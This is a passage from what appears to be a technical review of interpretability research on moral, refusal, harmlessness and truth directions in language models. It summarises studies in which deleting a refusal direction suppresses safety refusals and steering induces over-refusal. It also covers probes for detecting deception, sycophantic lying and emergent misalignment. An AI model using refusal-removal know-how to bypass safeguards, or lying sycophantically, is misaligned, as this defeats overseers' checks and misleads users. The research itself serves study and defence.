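Many open models did not rate morality and grammaticality independently. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. Cho and colleagues also measured where the sentences fell along difference-in-means directions for morality and grammaticality in the model's activations, and these positions had a correlation of 0.75 at the layer where it was highest. When they flipped the moral component of the activations while the model estimated prices, the correlation between its estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

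So a direction for moral value can affect judgements unrelated to morality. But two results count against a single axis of goodness. First, bad morals lowered the grammar ratings but bad grammar did not lower the moral ratings, although a shared component should let each affect the other. Second, the correlation between moral and economic positions changed sign, from 0.37 at an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B to −0.80 at a middle one. Cho and colleagues report that sentiment does not explain the link between moral and economic value. This makes emotion a less likely cause in their experiment, but it could still cause the overlap between foundations.

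### Why the two studies can both be right

Yu and colleagues describe the moral foundations as distinct axes, while Reblitz-Richardson finds that they share a component. These findings are compatible because the studies subtract different things.

Suppose each foundation's mean activation is the sum of a part common to all five and a part of its own. Subtracting the average of the other four foundations cancels the common part. The five resulting vectors add up to zero, and if they have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/4. This holds whether the original foundations had cosines of 0.26 or 0.9 with one another, so these vectors give no information about how much the foundations share.

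The contrast with social norms is less extreme. It cancels whatever immoral and merely unconventional behaviour have in common, which may include disapproval. But it also subtracts the same social-norm mean from every foundation, which tends to make the vectors similar, as the single pool of neutral sentences did.

| Contrast | What cancels | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation against the other foundations (Yu and colleagues) | Anything that all foundations share | What is distinctive about the foundation |
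| A foundation against social norms (Yu and colleagues) | Anything that immoral and unconventional acts share | Moral seriousness, emotion and the distinctive part |
| A foundation against matched neutral text (Reblitz-Richardson) | Length, sentence structure and topic | Moral content, emotion and the distinctive part |
| Good deeds against bad deeds (Cho and colleagues) | Being a moral matter at all | Good versus bad |

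Only the last contrast gives a direction for wrongness in the ordinary sense. A contrast between moral and neutral text gives a direction for moral subject matter, on which returning a lost wallet and stealing one may score similarly. If the six foundations share a component of this kind, it could represent moral subject matter rather than wrongness.

The moral direction also depends on the data used to extract it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson extracted a moral-versus-neutral direction from each of three datasets and compared them with a direction from all three pooled. The cosine with the pooled direction was 0.53 for fables and 0.36 for short everyday statements. Anyone decomposing a moral direction would therefore first have to specify which data it came from.

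### Dilemmas as a test of addition

Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with moral dilemmas is the most direct test of whether concepts combine by addition. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. The six foundations make 15 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 scenarios for each pair, and every scenario had a matched neutral sentence. Each pair had its own probe. If the model represents the nurse's dilemma as care plus authority, the explained share for those two foundations should be close to 1.

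A dilemma involves both care and authority, while wrongness covers acts that may involve only one of them. A perfect score would have shown that foundations can be added together, but not that wrongness is their sum.

| Directions used to explain the dilemma | Average over layers | Each dilemma's best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own two foundations | 0.091 | 0.118 |
| Two foundations it doesn't involve | 0.039 | 0.044 |
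| All six foundations | 0.109 | |

Even at the best layer, a dilemma's two foundations left about 88% of its direction unexplained. Choosing the best layer for each dilemma inflates the explained share, so the averages over layers are safer figures. Still, a dilemma's own foundations explained more than uninvolved ones at every layer. Results were nearly the same in the other two models. The best-layer shares for own and uninvolved foundations were 0.090 and 0.032 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.118 and 0.045 in the mixture-of-experts model. The two foundations contributed about equally in every dilemma except fairness against sanctity, where sanctity dominated.

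The figures in the table reveal something else when taken together. If two foundations have a cosine of 0.26 with each other, and each has a cosine of m with the dilemma, they explain a share of

2m² / (1 + 0.26)

A share of 0.091 then implies a cosine m of about 0.24 between a typical dilemma and each of its own foundations, and a share of 0.039 implies an m of about 0.16 with each of the other four. With these values, all six foundations together should explain a share of 0.10, close to the measured 0.109, so the rough calculation seems about right.

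Now take the plain average of all six foundation directions, which ignores what the dilemma is about. From the same cosines, it should explain

(2 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.16)² / [6 × (1 + 5 × 0.26)] = 0.09

That is about as much as the dilemma's own two foundations explain, so most of the overlap between dilemmas and foundations is with the component that all the foundations share. Averaging six estimates also reduces noise, which gives the average some advantage.

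If a dilemma direction were simply the sum of its two foundation directions, and any two foundations had a cosine of 0.26, it would have a cosine of 0.79 with each of its own foundations and 0.33 with every other foundation, a ratio of 2.4. The measured cosines are 0.24 and 0.16, a ratio of 1.5. Adding unrelated content or noise to the sum would shrink both cosines but leave their ratio unchanged, so the lower measured ratio suggests that the dilemmas have extra shared content beyond what the two foundations contribute. The dilemma directions do contain some of the sum, but it is a small part of them.

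### What the remainder contains

Reblitz-Richardson offers two explanations for the 88%. It may encode conflict itself, such as tension and trade-offs, so that the model represents a dilemma as a dilemma before reaching any verdict. Or it may reflect style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. A third possibility is noise, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

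He checked for noise by bootstrapping, the same comparison of resampled and full-data directions that he used for the foundations, but with a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8. The dilemma directions passed in 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer. But a threshold of 0.7 is too low to show anything. Suppose that each of n training pairs contributes a vector at right angles to all the others, so that there is nothing reproducible to find, and the direction is their sum. A resampled set, drawn with replacement, contains pair i a total of wᵢ times, and the cosine between the new sum and the original one is

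n / √(n × Σwᵢ²)

The average of wᵢ² is about 2, so the cosine is about 1/√2, or 0.71. Pure noise would pass.

If there is a real signal, the expected bootstrap cosine becomes 1/√(2 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine between directions from two independent sets of examples. The foundation directions had bootstrap cosines of about 0.82 in the middle and later layers, so ρ is about 0.5. These formulas apply to differences in means and are only a guide for probes, whose weights aren't simply sums of the examples. But they suggest that both kinds of direction are much noisier than "stable" implies.

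Noise of this size would change the main results. With a ρ of 0.5, the true average cosine between foundations would be about 0.5 instead of 0.26, so the shared component would be larger than it looks. If the dilemma directions had a ρ of 0.4, which is a guess, the layer-averaged share of 0.091 would correspond to a true share of roughly 0.4. The remainder would still be more than half of the dilemma direction, but well below 88%.

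Agreement across datasets is lower still. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the foundation directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from the original Moral Foundations Vignettes, using five vignettes per foundation. Each new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the earlier direction for the same foundation. With so few examples, much of the disagreement must be noise, but some may come from differences between the datasets.

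However, at least part of the remainder must be something real that the dilemmas share and the six foundations lack. At the thirteenth layer, dilemmas with no foundation in common had an average cosine of 0.196. By the same kind of rough calculation, their overlap with the six foundations accounts for about 0.07 of this, so the remainders must account for the other 0.13. Noise would not produce this similarity, because the dilemmas come from separate texts and their random errors would be unrelated.

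Dilemmas that share a foundation were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.273, an increase of 0.08. The foundation directions account for only about 0.01 of that increase. Two dilemmas about care therefore share something that the care direction mostly doesn't capture, perhaps because the direction is a noisy estimate or because the model represents care differently when it conflicts with something else. Part of the "remainder" may be moral content that better foundation directions would explain.

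The common content could still be either conflict or style, and some of Reblitz-Richardson's evidence favours style. The foundation directions and the dilemma directions formed two separate clusters, but the separation disappeared when he kept only the part of each direction inside the span of the foundation directions. A difference in style between statements and stories could explain this, but so could conflict lying outside that span.

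Two further sets of texts could separate the explanations. The first would contain short narratives that involve a single foundation and no conflict, and the second would contain hard choices with nothing moral at stake, such as choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. If the remainder mostly reflects style, it should resemble the direction for the first set. If it reflects conflict, it should resemble the direction for the second. Several hundred examples of each kind of dilemma would also help, since with 16 it is hard to tell how much of the remainder needs explaining.

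## Harmlessness, harmfulness and refusal

"Harmlessness" in a language model can mean at least three things: recognising harmful content, declining requests, or a general disposition to avoid causing harm. These don't always occur together. A model that translates a threatening letter for the police can recognise that the letter is harmful and still help. A model asked what it had for breakfast may decline to answer, even though answering would harm nobody. A model disposed to avoid harm can answer a question about drug interactions carefully without refusing anything.

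Harmlessness, harmfulness and refusal may also have different directions. Reversing a harmfulness direction gives a direction for "this text is benign", not for a disposition to avoid harm, because a model has to recognise harm to avoid it. The idea that harmlessness is a sum of honesty, non-manipulation and care makes most sense for the disposition, but most of the experiments are about recognition and refusal.

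### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Researchers can extract separate harmfulness and refusal directions from the same harmful and harmless requests by using activations at different tokens. The refusal direction is usually the difference in mean activations at the end of the chat template, just before the reply begins. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead took the difference at the last token of the user's request. They found a clearly different direction, which they interpreted as the model's representation of harm, separate from refusal.

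Chua and colleagues compared the two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and then fell, and at layer 27 they were nearly at right angles. Four other model families showed a similar structure.

The researchers also extracted directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The harmfulness direction was the mean for harmful answers minus the mean for benign answers, and the refusal direction was the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful answers. Because the mean for harmful answers appears in both differences with opposite signs, the cosine between the two directions would be −0.5 if the three means were equally far apart. At layer 27, it was close to zero, and each direction stayed aligned with its counterpart from the prompt. At layer 12, all four directions overlapped strongly, so whether harmfulness and refusal are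 separate depends on the layer.

Harmfulness and refusal scores also diverge on disguised harmful requests. Requests framed with a persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while reworded requests showed the opposite pattern. The model answered both kinds, so a high score on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activation that accompanies refusal had an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The choice of contrast may explain the difference from Llama. A refusal direction computed by contrasting harmful and harmless requests includes harmfulness wherever the activation encodes it, but one computed by contrasting refusal and compliance does not necessarily include it. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson measured cosines between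 harm and refusal directions from 0.16 to 0.98, depending on the token and the scaling. The highest value came from the end of the request, where he had built both directions from overlapping contrasts.

A cleaner test varies harmfulness and refusal separately. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to Gemma 2 9B into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. If each activation were the sum of a harmfulness vector and a refusal vector, subtracting the activations for harmful requests the model answered from those for harmful requests it refused would cancel harmfulness and leave refusal. The same subtraction for benign requests should give the same direction.

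The direction for refusing a harmful request and the direction for wrongly refusing a benign one had a cosine of only 0.28. Independent estimates of each direction agreed with cosines of 0.86 and 0.77, so noise alone would have lowered a perfect match only to about 0.8. The two directions therefore look mostly different. However, the four groups contain different requests. Benign requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process, and some of the difference may come from this wording.

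### From one refusal direction to a cone

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported that deleting one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This test records whether a model declined but not why or how, so it could not have distinguished different kinds of refusal.

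A direction that controls refusal also need not be the only one that does. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimizing their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction has the effect, of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and no λ is negative. Such a region is an n-dimensional cone. With two dimensions, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows.

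The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions had only weak effects, and in the Qwen family this happened faster in smaller models. The cosine between two directions in a cone can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it averages about 0.70 for two random directions in a five-dimensional cone.

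Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, yet deleting either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. This can happen because later layers can compute one direction from the other. So even if honesty and harmlessness directions were perpendicular, changing one could still change the other.

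The team therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which two directions are independent only if deleting either leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met it, and in Gemma 2 2B their effects on refusal were additive. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the search used the same target replies for every direction. An optimizer can also find directions that affect the output but that the model rarely uses. The team showed that changes to the input text could alter the strength of one of the directions, so real prompts could at least affect that one.

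### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues divided refusal by reason into 11 categories and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two cover incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last covers harmless requests that look unsafe.

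In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to right angles. Each direction came from only 32 requests on each side, but noise does not explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

The overall level of the cosines is harder to interpret, because ten of the categories used the same pool of benign requests. A shared pool can by itself produce cosines of about 0.5, as it did for Reblitz-Richardson's unrelated non-moral concepts, so cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are poor evidence of a shared refusal component. How the categories cluster is more informative. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or information formed another.

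Deleting directions gives better evidence that refusals have both shared and separate parts. After the researchers deleted the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the non-safety requests, so those refusals partly rely on something else. But a direction computed from all 11 categories together affected refusals in every category.

Steering made the categories look much more alike. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the benign ones. They conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

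But at that strength the model refused almost everything, which would hide any difference in the trade-off. Weaker steering in Llama 3 8B is a better test.

| Steering direction | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 26% |
| Six safety categories and over-refusal | 56–60% | 30–33% |
| Four other categories | 46–55% | 30–34% |

All the directions raised refusals of benign requests by similar amounts, but the safety directions raised refusals of harmful requests more. The direction for incomplete requests added about 2 points on harmful requests and 4 on benign ones, while the direction for help with crimes added 16 and 5. With 100 requests of each kind, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 2 and 16 is larger than that. So the directions have similar effects but aren't interchangeable. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete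 requests didn't raise refusals at all, even at full strength.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's limitations. The safety directions mostly produced refusals about harm or legality. The pattern was less consistent in other models. In Qwen, the most common refusals from the "treated as a person" direction were about safety.

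### How distinct directions can have the same effect

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on g · x, where x is the activation and g is a direction that later layers are sensitive to. Adding a direction r to the activation changes g · x by g · r, so two directions with the same dot product with g have the same effect on refusal.

This can happen because the directions share a component. Suppose the tendency to refuse increases along g = (1, 0, 0), and two refusal directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their cosine is 0.5, and each raises the tendency to refuse by 0.71. The second coordinate might make the reply mention the law, and the third might make it mention that the model has no body.

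But the same effect is possible with no shared component. Let g be (0.71, 0.71), and let the refusal directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The refusal directions are perpendicular, yet each again raises the tendency by 0.71. Here g is itself a sum of separate reasons to refuse. The cones resemble this arrangement more closely, since their basis vectors are perpendicular. It could also explain why cones weaken as they gain dimensions. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with g can't add up to more than 1, so if n of them have equal cosines with g, each cosine is at most 1/√n, or 0.45 for five directions.

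A score that records only whether the model refused is not enough to distinguish these arrangements. It also doesn't reflect differences in strength above the refusal threshold, since any push strong enough to make the model refuse gets the same score.

Joad and colleagues favour the shared-component explanation, based on SAEs for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on benign ones it answered. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 latents were the same in all 11 categories. A smaller number were specific to a few categories and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers.

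The overlap means less than it seems to, because most of the 1,000 latents in each list may have little to do with refusal. Steering worked best with only about ten latents, and the researchers describe lower-ranked ones as noisy. The meanings of the shared latents also varied with the data. For example, one latent's label concerned messages that harm the public in one dataset and unsupported file types in another. Still, steering with the top ten latents of each category reproduced the general rise in refusals, while random latents had much weaker effects.

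### What refusal depends on

If refusal were the model acting on its moral judgement, changing the moral content of a request should change the refusal and the judgement by similar amounts. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, in the experiment where he copied part of the activation between requests that called for opposite moral judgements. He also measured how far this moved the activation along the refusal direction, as a share of the movement from copying the whole activation.

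| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Sixteen moral directions reproduced two-thirds of the effect on judgement but only about 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did slightly better on refusal, reproducing 33% of the effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and only slightly on the model's broader moral knowledge.

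The harm direction leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained, though, so perceived harm is at most the largest part identified. The contrast with moral judgement is also uncertain. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test, so the experiment measures movement along a direction more than actual refusals.

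Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while one harm direction reproduced 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore appears to draw on broad moral content. Deleting Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while deleting random directions barely changed it. Deleting OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between. The moral directions reproduced 0.54 of its refusal effect and one harm direction reproduced 0.38, but with 19 pairs the comparison with judgement was inconclusive. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model reasoned, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content.

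Refusal also develops later than moral content. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions in OLMo-3 before and after assistant training, using checkpoints that its developers released from throughout the model's training. The moral directions had a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier versions. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, even though both estimates were highly reliable. A harmlessness direction that includes refusal may therefore contain something that assistant training added and that directions for honesty or care lack.

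### Splitting an "unsafe" vector into parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to decompose a broad safety-related direction without choosing the parts in advance. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on request-response pairs, some severely unsafe and some safe, and recorded the activations at each response token. From each unsafe activation they subtracted the most similar safe one, which should remove much of what the two tokens share. They then trained an SAE on the differences. It had only 16 latents, used about four for each difference, and could add latents but not subtract them.

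To interpret a latent, the researchers steered the model with it and asked another language model what had changed in the replies. Language-model judges then kept the latents that were consistent, relevant to the unsafe data and different from one another. This left between four and seven latents in each of four settings (two models, each at two depths). Most corresponded to harmful topics, including hacking, explosives, human trafficking, disinformation and grooming. Some resembled refusal, such as a latent that made the model claim a request was illegal or unethical.

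The topics are kinds of unsafe text rather than aspects of it, such as dishonesty. Disinformation and grooming come closest to the traits of interest, since they involve deceiving and manipulating people. But the judges kept only latents they considered relevant to the unsafe data, so the selection favoured recognisable harmful topics.

The full SAE reconstructed the difference-in-means vectors well. Across the unsafe vectors and comparison vectors for medical text, the average cosine between original and reconstruction was 0.96, an explained share of 0.92. But each reconstruction used 9 to 14 latents, including ones that the judges had rejected, so 0.92 is not the share explained by the named parts. Good reconstruction is also expected, because the SAE learned from differences whose average should be close to the vector it later reconstructed.

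The parts found depended on the researchers' choices. When they increased the number of latents from 16 to 128 in one setting, 33 parts survived instead of 7, and the topics became narrower. A different random seed gave broadly similar topics but different numbers of parts. The researchers also replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the differences as possible. Some of these directions were closer to traits, such as deception in Llama and empathy in Qwen. The method doesn't determine a direction's sign, so the empathy direction may point away from unsafe content. Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that their decomposition is the only correct one.

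Oddly, adding the whole unsafe vector did not make the models more likely to give harmful answers in three of the four settings. This may be because a vector labelled "unsafe" can combine harmful content with the tendency to refuse it. The researchers argue that the refusal-like latents counteract the rest of the vector, and a further experiment supported this at the shallower of the two depths in both models.

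### Harmlessness as a disposition

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted a direction for harmlessness as a disposition. To detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour, they used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts telling the model to have the trait and five telling it to have the opposite. They paired each system prompt with the same 30 questions and took the difference in means at the last token before the reply.

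The first four traits had positive cosines with one another in all four models, and on average negative cosines with the other three.

| Model | Average cosine among the first four traits | Average cosine between the two groups | Highest cosine between any two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | −0.38 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
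| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | −0.45 | 0.56 |

Harmlessness is therefore related to the other traits but distinct from each of them. The largest absolute cosine between any two traits was 0.66, so no single trait accounts for more than 0.44 of the harmlessness direction.

The highest cosines also limit which traits could add up to harmlessness. If harmlessness were exactly a sum of honesty, helpfulness and corrigibility with positive weights, it would have a cosine of at least 1/√3, or 0.58, with one of them, because those three have positive cosines with one another. Only Mistral has a cosine that high. But estimation error lowers measured cosines. When the researchers had a language model rephrase all the system prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals. Error of that size would lower the threshold to about 0.51, and only Qwen is clearly below that. In every model,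 harmlessness could still be a sum that also includes the reverse of power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

None of these studies regresses a harmlessness direction on honesty, non-manipulation and similar traits. Nghiem and colleagues have most of the necessary directions, though their seven traits don't include non-manipulation, and their average cosines allow a rough estimate. If harmlessness had the average cosines of its group, a least-squares fit on the other six traits would explain about 0.16 of its direction in Qwen, 0.30 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.36 in Gemma. The true shares are probably higher, because real cosines vary around their averages and a least-squares fit can use that variation. The estimates are still far below the roughly 0.77 that the original harmlessness direction would share with one from rephrased prompts.

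Refusal could account for part of the remainder. One harmlessness system prompt instructed the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and one opposing prompt instructed it to help with anything. Adding a refusal direction to the regression would show how much of the remainder comes from those instructions.

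## Honesty and truthfulness as candidate parts

A regression of harmlessness on honesty and other traits assumes that each trait has one direction, and that this direction is simpler than the one for harmlessness. Honesty is a good trait for checking these assumptions because researchers have studied directions for truth and deception extensively.

### Truth, belief and intent

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which depends on the facts, from honesty, which depends on what the speaker believes. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. Deception aims to give someone else a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a Mr. Bronston, who had held personal accounts in Swiss banks. When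 an examiner asked whether he had ever had one, he gave the true but misleading answer that his company had.

Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but it is much harder to establish whether a model believes it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) discusses a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, it might now believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. *Telling FIBS* (2026) likewise defines a knowing falsehood by what the model believes, and concedes that there is no general way to tell whether a model believes something.

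The labels used to train "truth" and "honesty" directions therefore stand in for different things.

| Direction | Examples on the two sides | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True statements and false statements | Whether the statement is true |
| Instructed deception | Text that follows a prompt to be honest or a prompt to deceive | What the prompt asked for |
| Spontaneous deception | Honest and deceptive replies, with no instruction to deceive | A judge's verdict on the reply |
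| Sycophantic lying | Replies that keep the model's earlier answer or drop it to agree with the user | Whether the model abandoned its earlier answer |

The sycophancy labels come closest to measuring what the model believes, because they compare its reply with what it said when the user had expressed no opinion. Even truth labels are ambiguous. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs.

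### Negation and the two-dimensional account

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the classifiers worked on topics outside their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifiers for a larger model. These were right about 82% of the time on unseen scientific facts, but only 37–41% on facts with "not" inserted, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

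Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements transfers to new topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this result against classifiers that use only the wording. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers was 97% accurate on Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the wording-only classifier.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

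a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same in affirmative statements but points from true to false in negated ones. The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. So t_P represents something like whether "Paris" and "France" are associated, regardless of whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

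The step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths G and P, the cosine between these two steps is

(G² − P²) / (G² + P²)

When G and P are equal, the cosine is 0, and the affirmative direction doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. When P is larger, the cosine is negative, and the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a cosine of −0.415 in a small Qwen model. The affirmative direction ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time for affirmative statements and 8% of the time for negated ones. The general direction did so 95% of the time for negated statements.

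In LLaMA3-8B, two components accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variance, and adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a large third component. A classifier based on t_G separated 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies in role-play scenarios with about 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, so some truth-related content is specific to a topic.

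Language models may not represent falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that 16 models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a separate signal for statements that are neither.

### Transfer across layers, tasks and prompts

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer for each of nine tasks. Six tasks were about which country cities are in, and ranged from single facts to counting the cities in a list. The other three were equations with one, two or three operations. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and are given as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one.

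At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple city facts had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the probe transferred to negated facts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage. That makes sense if the model first represents the association between Paris and France and only later applies the "not". The result also supports decomposition, since the truth of a simple fact is close to one direction at the right layer.

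Transfer between tasks was uneven at layer 25.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Single, negated and paired city facts | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | Below 0.65 |

Equations and city facts have almost no words in common, so the first row is strong evidence of a shared component. The failures are harder to interpret because the study did not check whether the model could do the harder tasks. If a model can't work out an equation, it may not represent whether the equation is true. Counting over five cities is a clearer case because the probe trained on that task found a signal that the transferred probe missed.

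The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple city fact and "Answer:" after it produced a direction nearly at right angles to the original one in early and middle layers. Differently worded questions produced closely matching directions. A question may make the model prepare a yes-or-no answer, in which case the probe could be detecting that answer.

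A single direction also performs poorly on mixed data. On familiar facts, Vicidomini found an AUROC of 0.94 for one direction and 0.99 for a full probe. On a mixture of two datasets, the figures were 0.64 and 0.84. Obscure facts explain only part of this gap, because the figures were 0.79 and 0.85 on the dataset of mostly obscure facts alone.

### General truth as a sum or a shared component

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true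 statement counted as the lie.

The labels are reversed for expectation-inverted lying, so a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disturbed the truth signal itself.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. But a direction that works on every dataset could be a sum of specific ones. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) for facts and along (0, 1) for sycophantic answers. Neither direction works for the other case, but (1, 1) works for both. So the question of whether a general direction is a sum or a shared component arises again within honesty. Probes for the five kinds of truth transfer to one another, so these kinds probably share a component. Transfer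 is poor for sycophantic lying, so including it makes the general direction look more like a sum.

Ying and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their steering results. On average, steering with specific directions raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05, and steering with the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are too small to confirm or rule out this explanation.

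The study also shows that ordinary cosines can be misleading. They accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer between probes, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations accounted for 98%. The 98% result is less impressive than it sounds, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, two probes can have a low ordinary cosine because they differ along dimensions in which activations hardly vary, so some honesty directions with low cosines may behave more alike than those cosines suggest.

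Assistant training made the model represent sycophantic lying less like the other kinds of truth and falsehood. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### One kind of deception or many

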